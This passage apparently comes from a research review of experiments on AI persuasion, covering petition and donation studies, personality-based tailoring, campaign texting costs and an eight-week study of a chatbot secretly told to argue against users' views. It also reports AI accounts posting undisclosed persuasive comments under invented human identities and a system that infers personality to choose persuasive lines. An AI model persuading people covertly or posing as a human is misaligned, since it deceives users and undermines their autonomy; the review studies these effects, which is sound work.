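Across conditions, the researchers found no correlation between how far a conversation shifted attitudes and how much it increased signing. The comparison of strategies is weak evidence on its own, because with only eight strategies a true correlation as high as 0.7 could go undetected. But the first experiment, which used much more varied prompts, showed no correlation either.

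Most of the attitude change came from people who didn't already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did, which helps to explain the result.

Suppose one persuadee starts at 2 on the seven-point scale of support and another starts at 6. A good argument might move the first to 3.5, a large change in attitude, but someone at 3.5 still has no wish to sign. The second can move up by one point at most, but already agrees and may need only a reminder, a plan or a reason to think that one signature matters. A prompt that asks for a commitment would therefore do more to get the second person to sign than a prompt full of new facts, though the facts would do more to raise the first person's rating.

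Attitudes still matter to action, since support for a petition makes a person easy to mobilise. But testing attitudes can lead developers to pick the wrong prompt as the most powerful. A developer who used the 2025 results to judge how well a model could gather signatures would have tested it with issue information, the least effective of the eight strategies.

### Giving to Save the Children

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues used the same charity as PersuasionForGood, Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, persuadees could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

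The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that performed best in the attitude experiments. The researchers told it to use impact information, which here meant concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

In the revised paper, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The June version put the increases at 17.2 and 6.4 pence, with the canvassers' effect barely distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.0 to 12.8 pence).

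The AI increased both the number of donors and the size of their gifts. In the June analysis, it raised 10.8 pence more per persuadee than the canvassers did, and the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher. Even if each extra donor had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6.0 pence of the difference, so at least 4.8 pence must have come from larger gifts by people who would also have given something to a canvasser.

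It is less clear how the AI did this. Persuadees answered 14 questions about what their partner had done, two for each of the seven separate strategies in the petition experiment. They rated the AI above the canvassers on every question, although it had been told to use only one of the strategies. Its lead was largest on helping them plan how to act (15.0 points), compared with 10.3 points on giving impact information. The AI may have used several strategies without being told to, or persuadees may have rated it highly on everything because they enjoyed the conversation.

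Wang and colleagues' 2019 study had no control group, so its donation rate of 54% among persuadees can't serve as a benchmark for these results. The 2026 experiment also used professionals instead of crowdworkers, and donations came from a separate bonus instead of the payment for the task.

As in 2019, the persuadees had very little money at stake. Linch argues that the claim about AI and professional fundraisers is overstated, because we may learn little about real donations from gifts of a fraction of a pound. By contrast, AppcoUK's canvassers had raised the £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Persuading someone to give that much of their own money may depend more on trust, which canvassers can build in person but here had to build by typing.

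### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the persuadees to a follow-up survey, typically about ten months after the conversation for people in the first two experiments and about five months after for those in the third. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

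In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 1% would be left after five months. The decline therefore seems steep at first and then slower, although the two sets of experiments involved different people and models. The researchers had not published a plan for the follow-up in advance, and people who answer a survey many months later may not be typical of all participants.

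Persuadees from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months and again chose how much to give. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on this second choice. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because even the estimate of the AI's immediate effect was uncertain by about six pence either way.

Fading matters less when the aim is a single act. Someone who signs a petition or gives 50 pence right after a conversation has already done what the persuader wanted, even if they would not do it again later. An election campaign that changes a voter's mind early needs the effect to last until the vote.

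## Do personality and moral values affect who is persuaded, and by what?

An average attitude shift of 10 points after a conversation could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that half the people moved 20 and the rest didn't move at all. When Moore and colleagues had people report their belief after every message from GPT-5, about half barely changed it. Personality and moral values might explain part of this variation.

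Personality and moral values may make some people easier to persuade than others, whatever the persuader does. They may also affect which strategies work, so that a story persuades one person and a statistic persuades another. And a system that knows something about a person's personality or values might use it to persuade them better. These claims need separate evidence. For instance, if agreeable people were easy to persuade by every strategy, a chatbot could use that fact to decide whom to approach, but it wouldn't help the chatbot choose a strategy.

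Researchers have found modest links between people's traits and whether they are persuaded. The evidence that particular strategies suit particular personalities is much weaker, and giving chatbots information about the person they are talking to has usually helped little.

### Agreeable people donated more often

Wang and colleagues tested whether persuadees' questionnaire scores were linked to donating. They used all 1,017 conversations, because this analysis didn't need strategy labels. Four of the 23 psychological scores were significantly linked to donating.

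| Score | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | Below 0.001 |
| Care (moral foundation) | 0.38 | Below 0.001 |
| Rational decision style | 0.25 | Below 0.05 |
| Benevolence (value) | 0.18 | Below 0.05 |

With 23 scores tested, about one would look significant by chance. Agreeableness and care would pass a Bonferroni correction, but the other two would not.

Zeng and colleagues list one persuadee's five personality scores as 3, 3.2, 3, 3.6 and 3, which suggests that each score is the average of five answers on a short scale. If so, one extra point of agreeableness is associated with 79% higher odds of donating (e^0.58 ≈ 1.79), for example a 64% chance instead of a 50% chance.

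Wang and colleagues conclude that agreeable and caring people are more likely to comply with a persuasive request. But those people may just be more generous. Suppose that after a conversation 60% of agreeable people donate and 45% of other people do. If 50% of the agreeable people and 35% of the others would have given without the conversation, persuasion added 10 points in both groups, and agreeable people are no easier to persuade. If 40% of each group would have given anyway, persuasion added 20 points among agreeable people and 5 among the others. PersuasionForGood has no comparison group, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

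For care and benevolence, prior generosity seems the more likely explanation, because someone who says that other people's suffering matters a great deal to them has a reason to help children before the conversation begins.

Agreeableness is harder to interpret because agreeable people may also dislike refusing a request. However, persuadees entered their donations in private, so nobody had to give out of politeness. If agreeable people had promised money only to be polite, they should have broken their promises more often. In the labelled conversations they seemed to break them less often (coefficient −0.34), though this result was not significant.

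Older persuadees also donated more. Wang and colleagues suggest that these persuadees may have had more money or children of their own, but income had almost no link to donating (−0.01).

A more informative test would be to ask people to support something that agreeable people don't already favour, such as a cut in foreign aid. If agreeable people were still persuaded more than others, generosity couldn't be the reason.

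### Are some people easier to persuade in general?

Psychologists have built questionnaires to measure susceptibility to persuasion directly. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, built a 54-item scale from earlier questionnaires in social psychology and behavioural economics. Its ten subscales measure characteristics that might make a person persuadable, and the total score is meant to measure general susceptibility.

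Another questionnaire gives a separate score for each of Cialdini's six principles. *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* used its 26 items, which include "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures". A person could score high on authority and low on scarcity, so this questionnaire is better suited to studying which strategy might work on whom.

Some researchers have linked the Big Five personality traits to how people say they respond to persuasion. In *Users' Responsiveness to Persuasive Techniques in Recommender Systems*, participants filled in a personality questionnaire and then rated how they would respond to a sentence based on each of Cialdini's principles, in general and when choosing films or shopping online. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PVP*, cite Oyibo and colleagues (2017) as evidence that the Big Five influence how susceptible people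 are to persuasive messages.

Self-ratings may be unreliable because people may not know what persuades them. Someone who says they ignore authority figures may still trust a doctor's endorsement without noticing its effect. A better test compares people's questionnaire answers with what they do when somebody tries to persuade them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues made this comparison with a chatbot in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. After the discussions, participants could change their answers. In three of the four experiments, they also completed the scale by Modic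 and colleagues.

Across those three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the scale were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end up with the model's answer. The link was weak and inconsistent within individual experiments. Most of it came from one subscale, need for cognition, which measures how much people enjoy thinking hard. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that subscale were less likely to be persuaded, also by 3.9 points.

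The language model in these experiments often had to defend a wrong answer, and people who enjoy thinking may have been better at spotting the flaws. They don't necessarily resist persuasion in general, because according to the elaboration likelihood model, careful thought makes weak arguments less persuasive but strong arguments more so.

Participants also filled in the scale after the conversations. Those whom a chatbot had just talked out of a correct answer may have rated themselves as more persuadable as a result, which could explain part of the link.

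How sure people were of their answer mattered far more than their score on the susceptibility scale. Among people who started with the right answer, Jones and colleagues estimate that the model persuaded 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. It would take a difference of more than five standard deviations on the susceptibility scale to match that gap. The same person may therefore be easier to persuade about billiard balls than about something they know well.

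In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), neither participants' knowledge of AI nor their trust in it predicted how much they were persuaded.

### Which strategy for which personality?

Wang and colleagues also used interaction terms in a logistic regression to look for strategies that worked better on some people than on others. An interaction coefficient measures how the link between a strategy and donating changes as a trait increases. Emotion appeals had almost no link to donating overall, but their interaction coefficient with extraversion was 0.54, so each extra point of extraversion multiplied the odds ratio for an emotion appeal by about 1.7.

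The next table shows some of the significant interactions. A positive coefficient means that the strategy was associated with more donations, or with a smaller drop in donations, among people who scored higher.

| Trait or value | Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Emotion appeal | 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | Personal-related inquiry | 0.76 |
| Neuroticism | Logical appeal | 0.43 |
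| Intuitive decision style | Foot-in-the-door | 0.47 |
| Agreeableness | Source-related inquiry | −1.34 |
| Authority | Personal-related inquiry | −0.97 |
| Purity | Source-related inquiry | −1.00 |

Some of these results are easy to explain after the fact. For example, anxious people might like a persuader who takes an interest in them. It is much harder to explain why agreeable people would be put off by the question "Have you heard of Save the Children?"

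Many of these results are probably due to chance. Wang and colleagues tested whether ten strategies interacted with five personality traits, six moral foundations and two decision styles, which makes 130 tests. If there were no real interactions, about 6.5 tests would still be significant at the 0.05 level on average. The tables mark at least 11. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 11 or more about 6% of the time, so the total is only weak evidence that any of the interactions are real. None of them would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below 0.0004.

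The sample was also small, with 252 persuadees. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so an extravert who chats about children may draw more emotional stories from the persuader and also be more inclined to give. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the interactions until someone has labelled the remaining conversations. Petrova and colleagues have now used language models to label all 1,017 conversations, so researchers could repeat the test on about four times as many people, although these labels are different and less reliable.

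Wang and colleagues report that Lukin and colleagues (2017), who studied single written arguments on social and political issues, found that conscientious, open and agreeable people were more convinced by emotional arguments. In PersuasionForGood, all three traits had positive interactions with emotion appeals (0.36, 0.71 and 0.34), but none was significant. The interactions with extraversion and neuroticism were also positive, so the agreement with Lukin and colleagues is weak support for matching emotion appeals to those three traits in particular.

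Kim and colleagues collected much more data, but on images. They showed 2,521 people in South Korea pictures that encouraged an action, such as giving up smoking or doing yoga every morning. The pictures used nine strategies, including showing a good or bad consequence and showing that many people already do it. Participants rated how strongly each picture motivated them, from 0 to 10, and completed questionnaires on the Big Five, values and moral foundations.

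Kim and colleagues found that this psychological information helped language models predict the ratings. But part of the improvement could come from differences in how people use the rating scale. If agreeable people give every picture a higher score, knowing that someone is agreeable improves the prediction without showing which strategy suits them. The ratings also measure how motivated people said they felt, not whether they quit smoking.

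### Moral reframing

Moral reframing is a form of matching in which the persuader keeps the same position but bases the argument on a moral concern the listener holds. For example, someone who wants stricter pollution laws might usually say that pollution harms children. To a listener who cares more about purity, they could say that it contaminates our drinking water and land.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested an argument of this kind in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). Liberals in the United States usually express more concern about the environment than conservatives do, but this difference largely disappeared after participants read a message about purity. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), the same researchers found similar effects on other issues. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more when the argument appealed to patriotism, and liberals supported military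 spending more when the argument appealed to fairness. Voelkel and Feinberg (2018) extended the approach to candidates and found that conservatives who read a criticism of Donald Trump based on loyalty supported him less than those who read one based on fairness.

These experiments randomly assigned the message, so the results are better evidence of matching than the interactions in PersuasionForGood. They also used real differences between groups that researchers had predicted in advance. But in most cases the groups were political, and conservatives and liberals differ in much besides their moral foundations, including which sources and symbols they trust. An appeal to patriotism might therefore work for reasons other than the moral value it expresses.

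Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) combined 702 experimental tests from the wider literature on matching messages to people's motives, such as their goals or values. Matching also made these messages modestly more persuasive on average, though the results varied widely between studies.

In live conversations, appeals to the other person's values have done less well. When Hackenburg and colleagues prompted models to find out the other person's moral values and argue from them, the models were less persuasive than with a plain request to persuade. The human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those based mainly on facts.

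Neither result refutes moral reframing. In the earlier experiments, the researchers knew in advance which group they were addressing and could polish a single text. A chatbot has to infer someone's values within a few turns, and if it infers them wrongly, its argument may not appeal to that person at all.

### How much can matching gain?

Even a clear difference between groups may be worth little to a persuader. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one that gives most weight to care and one that gives most weight to authority. A persuader has two messages, which shift attitudes by the following numbers of points:

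| | Message about care | Message about authority |
|---|---|---|
| People who stress care | 10 | 7 |
| People who stress authority | 8 | 9 |

Each group responds better to its own message, so the matching effect is real, but matching adds little over sending everyone the message about care. That single message requires no knowledge of the recipients and produces an average shift of 9 points, compared with 9.5 when each group gets its own message.

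Mistakes quickly use up this gain. If the persuader identifies the right group with probability q, the average shift is:

average shift = 9.5 × q + 7.5 × (1 − q)

Here 7.5 is the average shift when everyone gets the wrong message. When q is 0.75, the result is 9 points, the same as sending everyone the message about care. Personalisation is therefore worth doing in this example only if it is right more than three-quarters of the time.

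The gain from matching would be larger if the message about care did worse with people who stress authority. If it shifted them by only 4 points, the best single message would be the one about authority, with an average of 8 points, and matching would gain 1.5 points. Matching would gain nothing if the same message worked better for both groups, even if it moved one group much more than the other. An experiment on personalisation should therefore compare tailored messages with the best single message, because beating a weak or badly matched message is weaker evidence that personalisation helps.

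### Giving models information about the persuadee

Several studies have given language models information about the person they were trying to persuade, with conflicting results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles, including their personality and moral foundations, and people rated the matched messages as more persuasive. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes a similar result by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, who used AI to write political advertisements that fitted the reader's personality. The matched advertisements were significantly more persuasive, but the effects on individuals were small.

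Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, instead gave the model demographic information about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. In online debates, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human debaters. That comparison changes both the debater and the information, so measuring the value of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

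Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, divided Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. They had GPT-4.5 and human writers produce short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Each participant saw six posts and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's group, and some were tailored to the opposite group. For example, a young, religious, conservative man might see a post written for an older, non-religious, liberal woman.

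In the first experiment, with 658 participants, posts written for the reader's group did not raise significantly larger donations than generic posts. In the second, with 642 participants, these targeted posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of a quarter of a cent. The researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, so new wording can't explain the change for those posts. But the human-written posts came from new writers, who wrote for people like themselves.

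In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's well-matched posts about as persuasive as its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but its badly matched posts less persuasive (4.55). A charity unsure of its information about donors might do better with a generic post, though the badly matched posts were written for profiles that were wrong in every respect, which is an extreme kind of mistake.

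The most precise estimate for conversations comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three forms of personalisation in their British experiments:

- They put the persuadee's initial rating, and the person's own explanation of it, in the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party.
- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among candidate replies.

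On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the attitude effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. The information prompt, which required no knowledge of the persuadee, added 2.29 points, about five times as much. Argyle and colleagues similarly found that tailoring messages to people's characteristics and beliefs gave little or no advantage over a generic message.

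| Study | Information about the persuadee | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile, including personality and moral foundations | Higher ratings of persuasiveness |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality | Slightly more persuasive advertisements |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics and politics | GPT-4 more persuasive than human debaters |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Larger donations in one of two experiments |
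| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial attitude and reasons, sometimes with demographics and politics | 0.43 points more attitude change |
| Argyle and colleagues | Personal characteristics and beliefs | Little or no advantage |

Both studies that used personality had positive results, while the large British experiments didn't use it, so psychological information may be more useful than demographic information. But the personality studies tested written messages, and Matz and colleagues relied largely on people's ratings of how persuasive the messages were, which can mislead. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), recent experiments with a chatbot that asked for charitable donations found that changing its emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on what they gave.

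A profile may also be less useful in a conversation, because the persuadee's replies show which arguments the model needs to answer. If a persuadee objects that net zero will raise fuel bills, the model can respond to that objection without knowing the person's age or party. In the British experiments, every model could read the persuadee's replies, including those in the comparison group. A profile should help most when the persuader can send only one message, as in an advertisement.

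### Guessing personality from a conversation

Few people complete a personality questionnaire before they talk to a chatbot, so a system that wanted to use their personality would usually have to infer it. Zeng and colleagues built such a system from PersuasionForGood in 2024. It works in five steps:

1. A program reads each exchange between persuader and persuadee and estimates the persuadee's Big Five scores. It learned to do this from the questionnaire answers, and it updates its estimates as the conversation continues.
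2. A second program learns to predict the persuadee's next reply from the conversation so far, what the persuader says and the estimated personality.
3. The researchers swap the persuader's real lines for others from the dataset, and the second program generates the replies that this persuadee might have given.
4. A reward model, trained on the recorded donations, predicts how much each altered conversation would raise.
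5. A reinforcement learning program uses these predictions to learn which line to choose at each point.

The second step assumes that each reply depends on four things:

next reply = f(conversation so far, persuader's line, personality, noise)

The noise stands for everything else that affects the persuadee, such as their mood or the rent they have to pay. The program estimates the noise from the real reply, keeps it the same when the persuader's line changes, and tries to predict what this person would have said in response to the new line.

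The lines the system selected led to higher predicted donations than the original conversations did. But no new person took part, and the same reward model both guided the selection and predicted the donations. Searching for lines that the reward model scores highly tends to turn up some that it overrates. The researchers picked the alternative lines at random, so the altered conversations sometimes had a greeting in the middle or at the end until the researchers excluded greetings.

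The system also has little text from which to estimate someone's personality. Persuadees in PersuasionForGood wrote about 16 words per turn for ten turns, or roughly 160 words each, and much of that was small talk and questions about the charity. A person who answers briefly might be introverted or busy. If the estimates are often wrong, a system might do as well by using its best general approach on everyone.

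### Who is more vulnerable to AI than to people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tests whether 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics of the people being persuaded affected the size of the AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

One factor was the persuadee's attitude before the conversation. The AI led by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial support and by 3.7 points among those at the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain some of this difference. Among persuadees who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

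The other was how much people knew about the issue. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This fits the idea that the AI wins by supplying information, since a well-informed person has already heard more of it.

The researchers also split the persuadees into 49 overlapping subgroups based on the 14 characteristics. The AI had a significant lead of 3.3 to 9.0 points in 45 of them.

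These results are about the AI's lead over human persuaders, not how easily people are persuaded. Suppose an AI shifts agreeable people by 18 points and human persuaders shift them by 12, while for less agreeable people the shifts are 12 and 6. Agreeable people are much easier to persuade in this example, but the AI leads by six points in both groups, so a test comparing its lead across the groups would find no difference.

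The same experiments could test susceptibility directly because they include a control group. Comparing persuadees with control participants who have the same level of a trait would separate the effect of persuasion from the opinions such people already hold. For donations, this comparison could show whether agreeable people are easier to persuade or would have given more anyway.

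## How much do these effects matter outside experiments?

Language models have probably changed far fewer minds in ordinary life than the experiments might suggest, mainly because few people have conversations like those in the experiments. Researchers pay participants to talk with a persuader for several minutes about a subject the researchers chose. A campaign or charity has to find people first, and those people can ignore the message or leave at any point.

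### Reaching people and persuading them

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. Most experiments guarantee the first step and measure only the second. The effect on a whole audience depends on both:

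average effect = share who engage × effect on those who engage

To measure the first step, getting people to talk with a chatbot, the researchers ran an advertisement on Meta that offered people $1 to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. For the second step, changing people's views, they used a survey experiment in which a chatbot argued that immigrants living in the US illegally should qualify for lower college fees. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. A three-minute video worked equally well.

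The next table applies these results to a million people and compares the chatbot with a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The researchers assumed that the advertisement would have a hundredth of the video's lasting effect, since people outside an experiment may pay little attention.

| | Chatbot | YouTube advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the advertisement | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
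| People who engage | 8,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Lasting effect on them (points) | 5 | 0.05 |
| New supporters | 440 | 500 |

The chatbot's effect on each person is 100 times as large, but fewer than one person in 100 talks to it, so the total effects are similar.

### What a new supporter costs

Chen and colleagues also compared costs. They tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot, and estimated that YouTube advertisements cost $50 per 1,000 views, based on what political practitioners told them about the 2024 election.

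| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per new supporter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants from the survey website Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The $53 figure includes everyone who wrote at least one message. Counting only people who wrote at least two raises it to about $73. The paper calls each new supporter a vote, but the experiment measured support for a policy, which may not change how anyone votes.

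The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers assumed that it would keep all of its effect outside the experiment, while an advertisement would keep 1%. They had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect would survive. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, arguing that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

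With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per new supporter, cheaper than every chatbot method unless it lost about 98% of its effect. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so discounting the advertisement more heavily is reasonable. A difference between 1% and 100% is much harder to defend, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

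The supply of cheap conversations is also limited. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would produce only 5,500 new supporters at this rate.

Newer chatbots are better at persuading people once a conversation has started. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots increased support on an immigration issue about one and a half times as much as a campaign advertisement on the same issue did. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the cost of each new supporter by about a third, but it wouldn't bring more people into the conversation.

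### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to recruit anyone, because people already talk to it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what such a company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot's instructions.

They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight:

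- **Covert persuasion.** The chatbot argued against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
- **Control.** Participants used the ordinary chatbot.
- **Open persuasion.** Participants used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

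The researchers chose basic income because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and because it fits easily into conversations about work and money. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

| Measure | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (points) | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

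Low exposure was part of the problem. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to every group's home page, which raised the covert group's share to 60% by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

Low exposure explains only about a tenth of the shortfall, though. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it because of their group was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51). That is twice the overall effect but a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

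The arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one. People who heard more arguments because their conversations offered more openings for the subject were no more persuaded.

Timing probably also widened the gap. The open group answered the final questions immediately after their conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have last heard an argument weeks earlier. Among participants who had an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. Those participants weren't a random group, so this is only suggestive. Surveying the open group again a few weeks later would have made the comparison fairer, because the effects of single conversations fade.

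An earlier test in the same study suggests that the subject of conversation matters a great deal, and that undisclosed persuasion can work when people are sure to discuss the relevant subject at length. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

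Participants partly noticed the covert persuasion. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. But participants sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the chatbot about as much. They were also paid to use it, so the experiment can't show how many customers would leave.

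The study tested a restrained instruction on one issue. A company could also train its model to persuade or give it biased sources, and either might have a larger effect.

### How people judge AI outreach

Campaigns that contact people openly may face disapproval before the conversation starts. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to consider a campaign contacting them about an issue they found important. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact was a person or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

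In both countries, people judged persuasive outreach less acceptable and less beneficial than informational outreach. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. They rated outreach by AI worse than outreach by a person on the same five measures. A campaign could therefore lose goodwill among people who never speak to its chatbot but hear that it uses one.

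In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study, the penalty for AI did not extend to people's willingness to take part. Disapproval may also not stop a chatbot from persuading those who do talk to it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. But Chen's participants had agreed to take part for pay, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's were reacting to a description, so neither study shows how many voters would hang up or stop replying.

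### Chatbots in real campaigns

The clearest documented use is in campaign text messages. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a Republican strategist explains that a person usually writes the first message and AI takes over when someone replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, is mostly against AI but used the chatbots because he wanted voters to feel listened to, so campaigns do not always use them to persuade.

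Several companies have given figures. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes a Democratic-aligned group that hired Convos, a texting company, for a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. Vector Political, another texting company, gave its totals to NPR. The marketing news site CMOtech reports figures from companies that raised money by text.

| Use | Scale | Response |
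|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin court race | Over 1 million voters | Over 10,000 conversations (about 1%) |
| Vector Political's clients | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%) |
| Fundraising | Nearly 71,000 texts | 2% replied; 115 donations |

These rates are close to the 0.9% that Chen and colleagues found on Meta. Vector Political says that 5% to 10% of people respond, which would mean far more than 30,000 conversations if each text went to a different person. The company's count of texts may include repeated texts to the same people, or its response rate may include short replies that never become conversations.

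None of the companies reports a comparison group, so we can't tell what the conversations achieved. The candidate Convos supported won easily, but 10,000 conversations with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points would have added only about 500 supporters. Some of the 115 donors might have given in response to an ordinary fundraising text.

Low response rates matter less when each success is worth a lot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, lists scams among the possible uses of persuasive AI. Suppose a fraudster pays $3.68 per conversation and one conversation in 1,000 brings in $10,000. The fraudster takes in an average of $10 per conversation, and so makes a profit even though 99.9% of the conversations fail. A campaign with the same costs and success rate would pay $3,680 for each new supporter.

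### Does the lack of evidence mean a lack of persuasion?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in elections, foreign propaganda and social media and found almost none, though one might expect to see them if AI persuasion were powerful in practice. He argues that persuasion is easy in experiments because participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive.

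Tadepalli's election evidence is weaker than his general argument. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of them (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

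But an advertisement made with AI is a one-way message, so we can't infer much about conversations from its failure. Republicans might also have done even worse without the advertisements. An effect of a fraction of a point would be too small to detect with a polling error of four points.

His evidence on AI texting is more relevant. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. He also cites the five operations described in OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda, none of which gained a real audience. These cases support the view that reach is the main obstacle, although OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught.

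Successful covert persuasion would be hard to observe. Even legal uses can be hard to count, since texting companies told NPR that their clients don't want publicity. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on Change My View, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. This shows that an undisclosed AI can persuade people who weren't paid to listen. But people post on that forum to have their opinions challenged, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

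People may also bring political questions to a chatbot themselves. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. At the 0.51% rate, someone who had 200 conversations before an election would average about one on elections or voting. But a few politically engaged people probably account for many of these conversations, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

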